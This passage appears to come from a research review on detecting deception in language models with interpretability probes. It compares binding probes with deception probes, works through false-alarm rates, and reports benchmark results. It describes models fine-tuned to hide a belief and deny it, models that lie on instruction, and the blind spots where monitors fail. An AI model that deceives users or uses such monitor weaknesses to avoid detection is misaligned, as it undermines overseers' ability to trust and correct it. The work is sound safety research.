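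| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the J-space component | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace with as many directions as the J-space component | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space component (16 words) | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

So the activation contains the roles, but the J-space component contains hardly any information about them. Probes that multiply pairs of numbers, which can read a tensor product, didn't help, and neither did reading other layers. This is the clearest test so far of the older prediction that a sum of concepts loses their roles.

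Dawlah and colleagues may have underestimated how much the J-space can represent about roles, because they asked about roles after the sentence, when the question could no longer affect the activations they read. Gurnee and colleagues found that what enters the J-space depends on the task. When they asked for a part of speech before showing a passage, "adjective" and similar words appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. When they asked only for the next word, none of these words appeared. A model that was planning to deceive someone might be more likely to represent the roles in its J-space, but nobody has tested this.

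The second experiment tried to change the roles. The researchers found a direction that raised the log-odds of a person's name as the answer, and pushed activations along it. The push could raise the log-odds by favouring the name in any role, or by changing the role. In the example above, the average log-odds are +8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. A push that only favours "doctor" raises both averages equally, so the gap stays the same. A push that makes the doctor an agent should mostly raise the average for the patient sentences, which would narrow the gap.

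On Gemma-3-12B, the pushes moved the log-odds by +0.94 and −0.99, compared with −0.01 for a random direction. But in all three models, they changed the gap no more than control pushes did, such as a push along the direction for someone not in the sentence. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the directions steer what the model reports about roles without changing how it assigns them.

This result is weak because a check on the strength of the researchers' edits failed. Swapping one person's word direction for another's, such as "doctor" for "nurse", should have raised the new word's probability by at least 0.05, but it raised it by less than 0.005 in every model. The researchers accept that their pushes may also have been too weak to reach the binding. They edited one layer, whereas the successful swaps in Claude covered many layers and every token. The formula for the push also doesn't confine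 it to the J-space, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the lens than the probes are.

In the third experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions and compared the harm to answers about roles with the harm to answers about which person fitted a professional description. Removing these directions at the person's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT lowered accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on descriptions stayed at 92%. The model lost 27.5 percentage points more of its margin on roles than on descriptions, compared with 0.6 points more when the researchers removed random directions.

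The effect also appeared with two other versions of the lens. One was the R-lens, which *R-Lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) describes as the J-lens with a small change to how it computes the sensitivities. The effect did not appear at the end of the sentence or in Qwen3.6-27B. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the directions at the person's token also damaged the answers about descriptions, so that result is hard to interpret. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only model trained to follow instructions and is also larger than Gemma-3-12B, so either its training or its size could explain the difference.

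The positive result doesn't mean that the word directions contain the role. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" both begin with "The doctor", so a model that only attends backwards has the same activation at "doctor" in both. Removing word directions at that token can't erase the role, because the model hasn't worked it out yet. It might instead erase something the model later needs to attach the role, such as an order tag.

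### Do role probes work on new words?

The probes that read roles almost perfectly were trained and tested on sentences about the same pairs of people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two pairs, such as doctor/nurse and teacher/student, and tested it on driver/passenger, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28.3%, well below chance.

The probe may have learned combinations such as "doctor as agent" and "teacher as agent", like a network with conjunctive units, without learning what agents have in common. This would explain its success on familiar words, but such a probe should guess on new ones and score about 50%. This probe scored 28.3%, so reversing all its answers would make it right 71.7% of the time.

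The researchers blame the probing setup, because the reversal occurred in every part of the activation they tested. The J-space probe's score on new pairs supports this explanation. It was 32.0%, so reversing the probe's answers would give 68.0%, which is higher than the 57% to 59% it scored on familiar pairs. That would implausibly mean the probe read roles better from unfamiliar words, so it was probably responding to something else in the sentences.

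They don't identify what that was, but a balanced design can produce this pattern. Suppose some irrelevant feature of the sentences occurs equally often with agents and patients across all three pairs. If it occurs slightly more often with agents in the two training pairs, it must occur more often with patients in the third. A probe that relied on it would be wrong more often than right on that third pair.

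The two explanations are compatible. A strong, general role direction should have outweighed a feature like this, so the probe probably didn't find such a direction at the end of the sentence. The model may still have one. McCoy and colleagues' equation worked for combinations of word and role that weren't used to fit it, and training on only two pairs of nouns does little to make a probe separate roles from words. Training on dozens of pairs would be a better test.

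Transfer was better at the person's own token, where a probe of the full activation scored between 59% and 64% on new pairs. Even a perfect probe would average only 75% there on active and passive sentences like those in the table, because the role can't yet be determined when the person comes first. The J-space probe scored 51% to 52%.

Probes could also read roles from attention. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of roles in the hidden units of four models, but they found that some attention heads captured roles regardless of the sentence's syntax. A monitor would have to recognise "model" and "user" in either role, so its developers should test it on words absent from its training data.

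### Tools that write sentences

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation **h** into a text z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

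‖**h** − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output.

These texts can express roles. In a version of the blackmail test, one included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which makes the model the target. But it is hard to tell whether the role came from the activation or from the verbalizer's guess at a plausible sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts were more reliable about themes than about details. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentioned. A text that reverses who deceived whom gets a detail wrong but keeps the theme, so we should expect such errors.

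Training may do little to prevent mistakes about who did what to whom. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, and the information about roles could easily be in the rest. A simple test would be to swap "the model" and "the user" in a description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it doesn't, training doesn't reward the verbalizer for getting the roles right. The researchers tried paraphrasing the texts, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points, but they don't report swapping roles.

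In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead train a model, called an *activation oracle*, to answer questions about another model's activations, which they insert into the oracle's prompt. Part of the training is to predict up to 20 tokens before or after those the activations came from. This might help an oracle preserve roles, since it rewards getting the words in the right order.

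Their evaluations mostly ask for one fact at a time. In one, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's activations. The evaluation closest to a test of binding uses models trained on biographies of 100 fictional people. Given a prompt with a person's name, the oracle has to supply that person's favourite food or another attribute. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. But each prompt names only one person, so the test can't show whether an oracle would confuse two people in the same passage.

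No published test of either tool seems to cover role reversals. The newest evaluations of natural language autoencoders, in Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), cover hidden knowledge, misleading hints and silent fabrication. Dawlah and colleagues suggest running their comparison on these autoencoders. McCoy and colleagues' decoder gives some reason for optimism, because it could rebuild simple sentences from a single activation, although they had trained it specifically for that.

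Success on such a test could still mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. If the model had misread "the user deceived the model" as "the model deceived the user", such an oracle would report that the user deceived the model, and the monitor would miss the model's mistake.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a format that would suit a better test, in which a reader sees a tool's description of an activation and has to pick the true account from several candidates. Readers did somewhat better with autoencoder texts than with an oracle's answers. Researchers could offer the two plans that Dawlah and colleagues contrast, one in which the model is the deceiver and one in which the user is, so that a reader couldn't choose between them from a description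 that contained only the right concepts. Researchers should also include sentences that the model itself gets wrong, and check whether the description matches the text or the model's mistaken reading of it.

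## Can binding probes expose a deceptive output?

A monitor might catch a false statement without information about why the model made it. Suppose a passage says that Alice lives in Laos, but the model tells a user that she lives in Peru. If a probe shows that the model has bound Alice to Laos, the monitor can flag the answer.

Feng and colleagues had this kind of use in mind for propositional probes. They suggest that whatever makes a model answer unfaithfully might change how it acts on its beliefs without changing the beliefs. This seems especially plausible for deception, since keeping track of where Alice really lives would help a model mislead someone about it.

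A model that only attends backwards computes its activations on the passage before it begins its answer, so a later decision to lie can't change them. However, those activations show only how the model read the passage, not what it retrieved when it answered. The monitor should not probe the answer itself, because the sentence "Alice lives in Peru" probably binds Alice to Peru wherever it appears.

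For a disagreement between probe and answer to reveal deception, four things must be true:

- The model bound the fact correctly when it read the passage.
- Whatever made the answer false left the binding where the probe can read it.
- The probe read it correctly.
- The model meant to mislead someone, and didn't just make a mistake or follow an instruction.

Feng and colleagues' adversarial tests provide some evidence on every element of deception except intent. The researchers wrote the injected instruction and trained the backdoor, and the model picked up its gender bias in training rather than planning it. Nobody seems to have tested a propositional probe on a model that chose to deceive.

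### What a disagreement can mean

Misbinding, misreading and unfaithful output can each make the probe and the answer disagree. The table lists every case in which the probe or the answer is wrong, for a passage in which Alice is in Laos and Bob is in Peru.

| Probe reports | Model answers | Model represents | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | Peru | Laos | Unfaithful output, which the probe exposes |
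| Laos | Peru | Peru | Misbinding: the model is sincerely mistaken, and the probe doesn't pick up its mistake |
| Peru | Laos | Laos | Misreading: the answer is honest |
| Peru | Laos | Peru | Misbinding: the model contradicts what it represents and happens to be right |
| Peru | Peru | Peru | Misbinding: the probe repeats the model's honest mistake |
| Peru | Peru | Laos | Unfaithful output, which the probe misses by making the same error |

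Misbinding leads to a disagreement only if something else also goes wrong. For instance, the probe might pair words by order of mention while a stereotype leads the model to pair them differently.

The monitor has access to only the first two columns, so if the probe reports Laos and the model answers Peru, it can't distinguish a lie from a sincere mistake. Checking the passage doesn't help, since the country given there is Laos in both cases. If the probe reports Peru and the model answers Laos, checking the passage does show that the answer is correct, though it could still be a failed attempt to deceive.

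If the probe and the output both give Peru, the monitor raises no alarm and misses the lie. When the passage has only two people, Peru is the only wrong country in it, so a swap error by the probe will match any lie that uses the passage's countries. With ten people, and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong countries, the probe's error would match the lie only one time in nine.

A probe can read a binding correctly and still disagree with the model's output when the model isn't being deceptive. On Ravulapalli and colleagues' crowded lists, a probe found the right pairing in about 32% of the cases where the models made ordinary errors. A probe can also return the original fact when a model correctly answers "Box B" after a swap or correctly reports a character's false belief.

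An investigator could follow up an alarm by asking about Alice in a setting that gives the model no reason to lie, or by patching the binding. Each check takes work, so it matters how many alarms are false.

### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose that 1 output in 1,000 misreports a binding that the model has right. The probe catches 95% of these outputs, but it also misreads the binding in 2% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 outputs:

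- 100 misreport a binding, and the probe catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the probe raises a false alarm on 1,998 of them.

The share of alarms that are real is therefore

95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%.

The result depends mostly on how often the probe misreads honest outputs:

| Honest outputs misread | Alarms per 100,000 outputs | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 195 | 49% |
| 1% | 1,094 | 8.7% |
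| 2% | 2,093 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 10,085 | 0.9% |
| 33% | 33,062 | 0.3% |

The bottom row is roughly what we would get from a monitor that reads 20 bindings, each with 98% accuracy, and raises an alarm if any looks wrong.

Crowded contexts could therefore produce false alarms that look like deception. If misreading rises from 2% to 10% because a log mentions more people, the alarm rate rises from 2.1% to 10.1%. A developer might conclude that the model lies more in long and complicated tasks, even though its honesty hasn't changed. If the model did begin to lie twice as often, the alarm rate would only rise from 10.09% to 10.17%, which would be much harder to notice.

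Retrieval failures also cause false alarms. Suppose a model answers 5% of questions about a crowded log wrongly, and a probe can read the correct pairing in 32% of those cases. Then 1.6% of outputs would set off a false alarm. If 0.1% of outputs are deceptive, that is 16 false alarms for every deceptive output. A better probe wouldn't prevent these false alarms, because the probe has already read the bindings correctly.

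A developer could estimate the rate of false alarms from outputs known to be honest and correct, in contexts with the same number of people and facts. The threshold for an alarm could then depend on that number. But a stricter threshold would also miss more lies.

### Probes that look for deception directly

A *deception probe* scores a whole response, rather than individual facts, by how deceptive the model's activations look. In a prominent 2025 example, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a model the same factual statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two conditions apart. To score a new response, they averaged the classifier's output over the response's tokens. They set the alarm threshold so that the probe should flag 1% of ordinary responses.

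The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the method called for scores for whole responses. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. If 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 7% of the responses this probe flagged would actually be deceptive.

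Cooney and colleagues then tested whether such detectors work on more capable models and on lies that come from training. For prompted lies, they used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, with 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, detection was better on more capable models, which is encouraging because monitoring matters most for them.

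The trained lies came from 13 models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One kind of model believed that the user was female. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. In its written reasoning, which the deception probe didn't score, it mentioned both the belief and the plan to deny it.

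The table gives each detector's median *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

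Another language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 82%. But the researchers kept only the cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief, so the comparison favours a model that reads it.

Fine-tuning doesn't explain all of the decline. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt rather than fine-tuning to make a model hide its belief about the user's gender, Goldowsky-Dill's probe was still close to chance. But the "did you lie?" probe reached 85% on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused that probe's decline.

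### Later benchmarks

*Liars' Bench*, by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, is a benchmark of several kinds of lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested seven types of probe on four of those kinds, using the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The scores below are AUROCs for a simple linear probe about two-thirds of the way through the layers. An AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

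| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question with harmful uses | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something harmful | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The right-hand column comes from a probe on a follow-up question, so the two columns differ in more than training data. Still, the activations clearly contain information that distinguishes lies from honest answers in each dataset, and a probe trained on other data doesn't detect it. More complex probes didn't solve this.

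A score of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, since the probe ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones 87% of the time. This may be because a model that falsely denies dangerous knowledge sounds like a well-behaved model refusing a request.

A propositional probe in its current form couldn't run on any of these four tests. The lies concern the model itself, what it learned in training, or a secret from fine-tuning, so no passage states the relevant fact.

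Some probes transfer better. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the others but did poorly on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every kind did well on all of them.

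There may also be no single signal of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved their results by only 0.032 with one general probe, compared with 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight. They recommend that developers decide which type of deception they are worried about and use a probe for it.

Training a whole language model as the detector doesn't avoid the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. The models' AUROC reached 0.95 on kinds of lies in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without this training when asked whether the response was a lie. Researchers should therefore compare any probe with asking the model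 whether it lied, at least for models that haven't learned to deny their lies.

### What deception probes may detect instead

A probe can distinguish honest from dishonest training examples by detecting a feature that merely accompanies honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests in which honesty and such a feature do not occur together. In one, a model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The two candidate answers are "(13)", the correct sum in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", an incorrect sum in square brackets.

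On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tested usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful, and the exception scored far below chance on some of the other tests. Most of these probes seem to rely heavily on whether the model followed its instructions, which is a serious flaw if a model can deceive people while following someone's instructions.

They also collected 8,916 answers from models playing either their usual assistant role or a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, the characters gave all the false answers and the assistant gave all the true ones. Most probes did well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, but a probe could succeed by detecting which character the prompt had asked for.

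The researchers then put the true and false answers after the same prompt. The Goldowsky-Dill probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The Goldowsky-Dill probe trained on role-play stayed higher, at 0.82.

von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions for which the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It scored about 0.98 whether or not the prompts differed. This is good evidence that better training data can remove a known flaw, but there may be others. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for known flaws and still scored 0.17 when the true and false answers followed the same prompt.

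Binding probes avoid this problem because they aren't trained on honest and dishonest answers. When Feng and colleagues injected an instruction that called for wrong answers, the propositional probe still returned the facts in the passage. However, the probe can mistake order of mention for the correct pairing, because the two usually coincide.

### Which outputs count as lies?

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that training on labelled statements can isolate truth. People can only label statements they are sure are true or false. A probe for "most people believe this" or "this appears in textbooks" would do as well on these statements as a probe for truth.

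They also criticise methods that drop the labels and require only that a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1. Let *x* be any statement and P any property, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(*x* and P) + Pr(not *x*, or not P) = 1.

A probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" therefore passes the test. Probes of this kind trained on LLaMA-30b were 50% to 57% accurate, and 50% was the lowest possible score. Some of them had only learned to detect the word "not".

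They leave open the possibility of such probes, since they consider whether a model has beliefs to be largely an empirical question. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues partly answers this objection, but it rules out only the alternatives its designers thought of. Binding experiments answer it better because the experimenters paired the names and countries at random, so "Alice lives in Laos" is not a common belief or a claim found in textbooks.

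To test whether a deception detector works, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody has enough of these examples. Their concern is strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

A stick insect fools predators without any strategy, whereas a poker player's bluff depends on what the player expects the opponent to think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the insect, and so is Feng and colleagues' backdoored model. If so, a probe that works on the backdoored model may not work on a model that lies strategically.

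Role-play is harder to classify. One test casts the model as a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. The benchmark would label the reply dishonest, but the model may have been writing dialogue for a character who lies, which isn't the same as lying to the user.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was false but honest.

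Sometimes the output itself casts doubt on the label "deceptive". In another test, the user claimed that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which is odd if the aim was to deceive the user.

Researchers have three main replies:

- *Look for lies instead of deception.* Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model believes, whatever the motive. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection competition that used this definition and established the belief by asking the model repeatedly without any pressure to lie.
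- *Fix whose beliefs count.* von Klinski and colleagues measure lies against what the model says in its usual assistant role. A flat-earther character's claims then count as lies, because they could mislead a user as much as an intentional lie could.
- *Verify the belief.* Cooney and colleagues looked for it in the model's written reasoning, and then checked whether it affected unrelated tasks such as the French translation. The better of their two base models acted on the user's supposed gender in 78% of new situations.

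These replies make the labels clearer but have drawbacks. A detector of known falsehoods would flag fiction as well as fraud, and one tested on lies that appear in written reasoning might miss lies from a model that doesn't write its reasoning out. Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge that to prove a model is lying, researchers must already have some way to detect the lie, so the tests leave out the hardest cases.

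Labelling is also difficult in practice. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. In some of their examples, the model picked a wrong answer because it had a star beside it, then gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. The model may have had no access to the real cause, in which case it was making up an explanation without concealing anything.

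Binding research can help identify a model's beliefs, but not its motives. Smith and colleagues point out that if we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often guess the third. Here, the action is the model's output. For a fact in a passage, patching can show that the model uses the binding, which is better evidence of belief than most lie-detection tests have. But a model with a correct binding might give a false answer because of an instruction, a trained reflex or a failure to retrieve the fact, rather than a wish to mislead.

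### What each kind of probe would miss

The table gives predictions based on how the probes work. Nobody seems to have run both kinds on the same outputs.

| Case | Binding probe | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| The model lies about a fact in a passage | Could catch it and identify the false fact | Could catch it, but not identify the fact |
| A trained reflex produces the wrong answer | Could catch it if the binding is still readable | May miss it, because there may be no intent to detect |
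| The model falsely denies knowing how to do something | Misses it, because no passage states the fact | Could catch it |
| The model misleads someone by leaving out a fact | Misses it, because nothing in the answer is false | Could catch it |
| The model has the right binding but fails to retrieve it | Raises a false alarm | Should raise no alarm |

Neither kind of probe would reliably show who is deceiving whom. Propositional probes don't record roles, and the word lists that Dawlah and colleagues tested contain little information about roles. A deception probe that responded to the concept of deception might also trigger when a user is deceiving the model.

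The two kinds of probe seem to have different weaknesses, so a monitor could raise an alarm only when both flag an output. The binding probe in the base-rate example catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest outputs, while Goldowsky-Dill's probe catches 73.2% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest outputs. If their errors were independent, the two together would catch 70% of lies and flag only 0.02% of honest outputs. With 1 lie in 1,000 outputs, about 78% of the alarms would be real, compared with 4.5% for the binding probe alone.

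This is close to a best case, because the 73.2% figure comes from lies that researchers prompted. On Cooney and colleagues' trained lies, the probe's balanced accuracy was 52%. If it still flagged 1% of honest answers, it caught only about 5% of those lies, since (5% + 99%) / 2 = 52%. A monitor that required both alarms would then miss about 95% of those lies, even with a perfect binding probe. It would be safer to let either probe trigger a follow-up that takes little compute, such as a question to a fresh copy of the model, and keep the joint alarm for the most urgent cases.

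A direct comparison would need false answers about facts that are in the context. DolusChat, a dataset by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, comes close. It pairs truthful and dishonest responses to the same prompt, and the dishonest ones contradict or distort what the prompt says. Another option is a scenario where a trading bot acts on an illegal tip and its manager asks whether it had inside information. The model can choose whether to lie, though Smith and colleagues would ask whether it is only playing a part. Either test should include crowded contexts and honest mistakes, because a binding probe is most likely to wrongly flag an honest model as deceptive in those cases.
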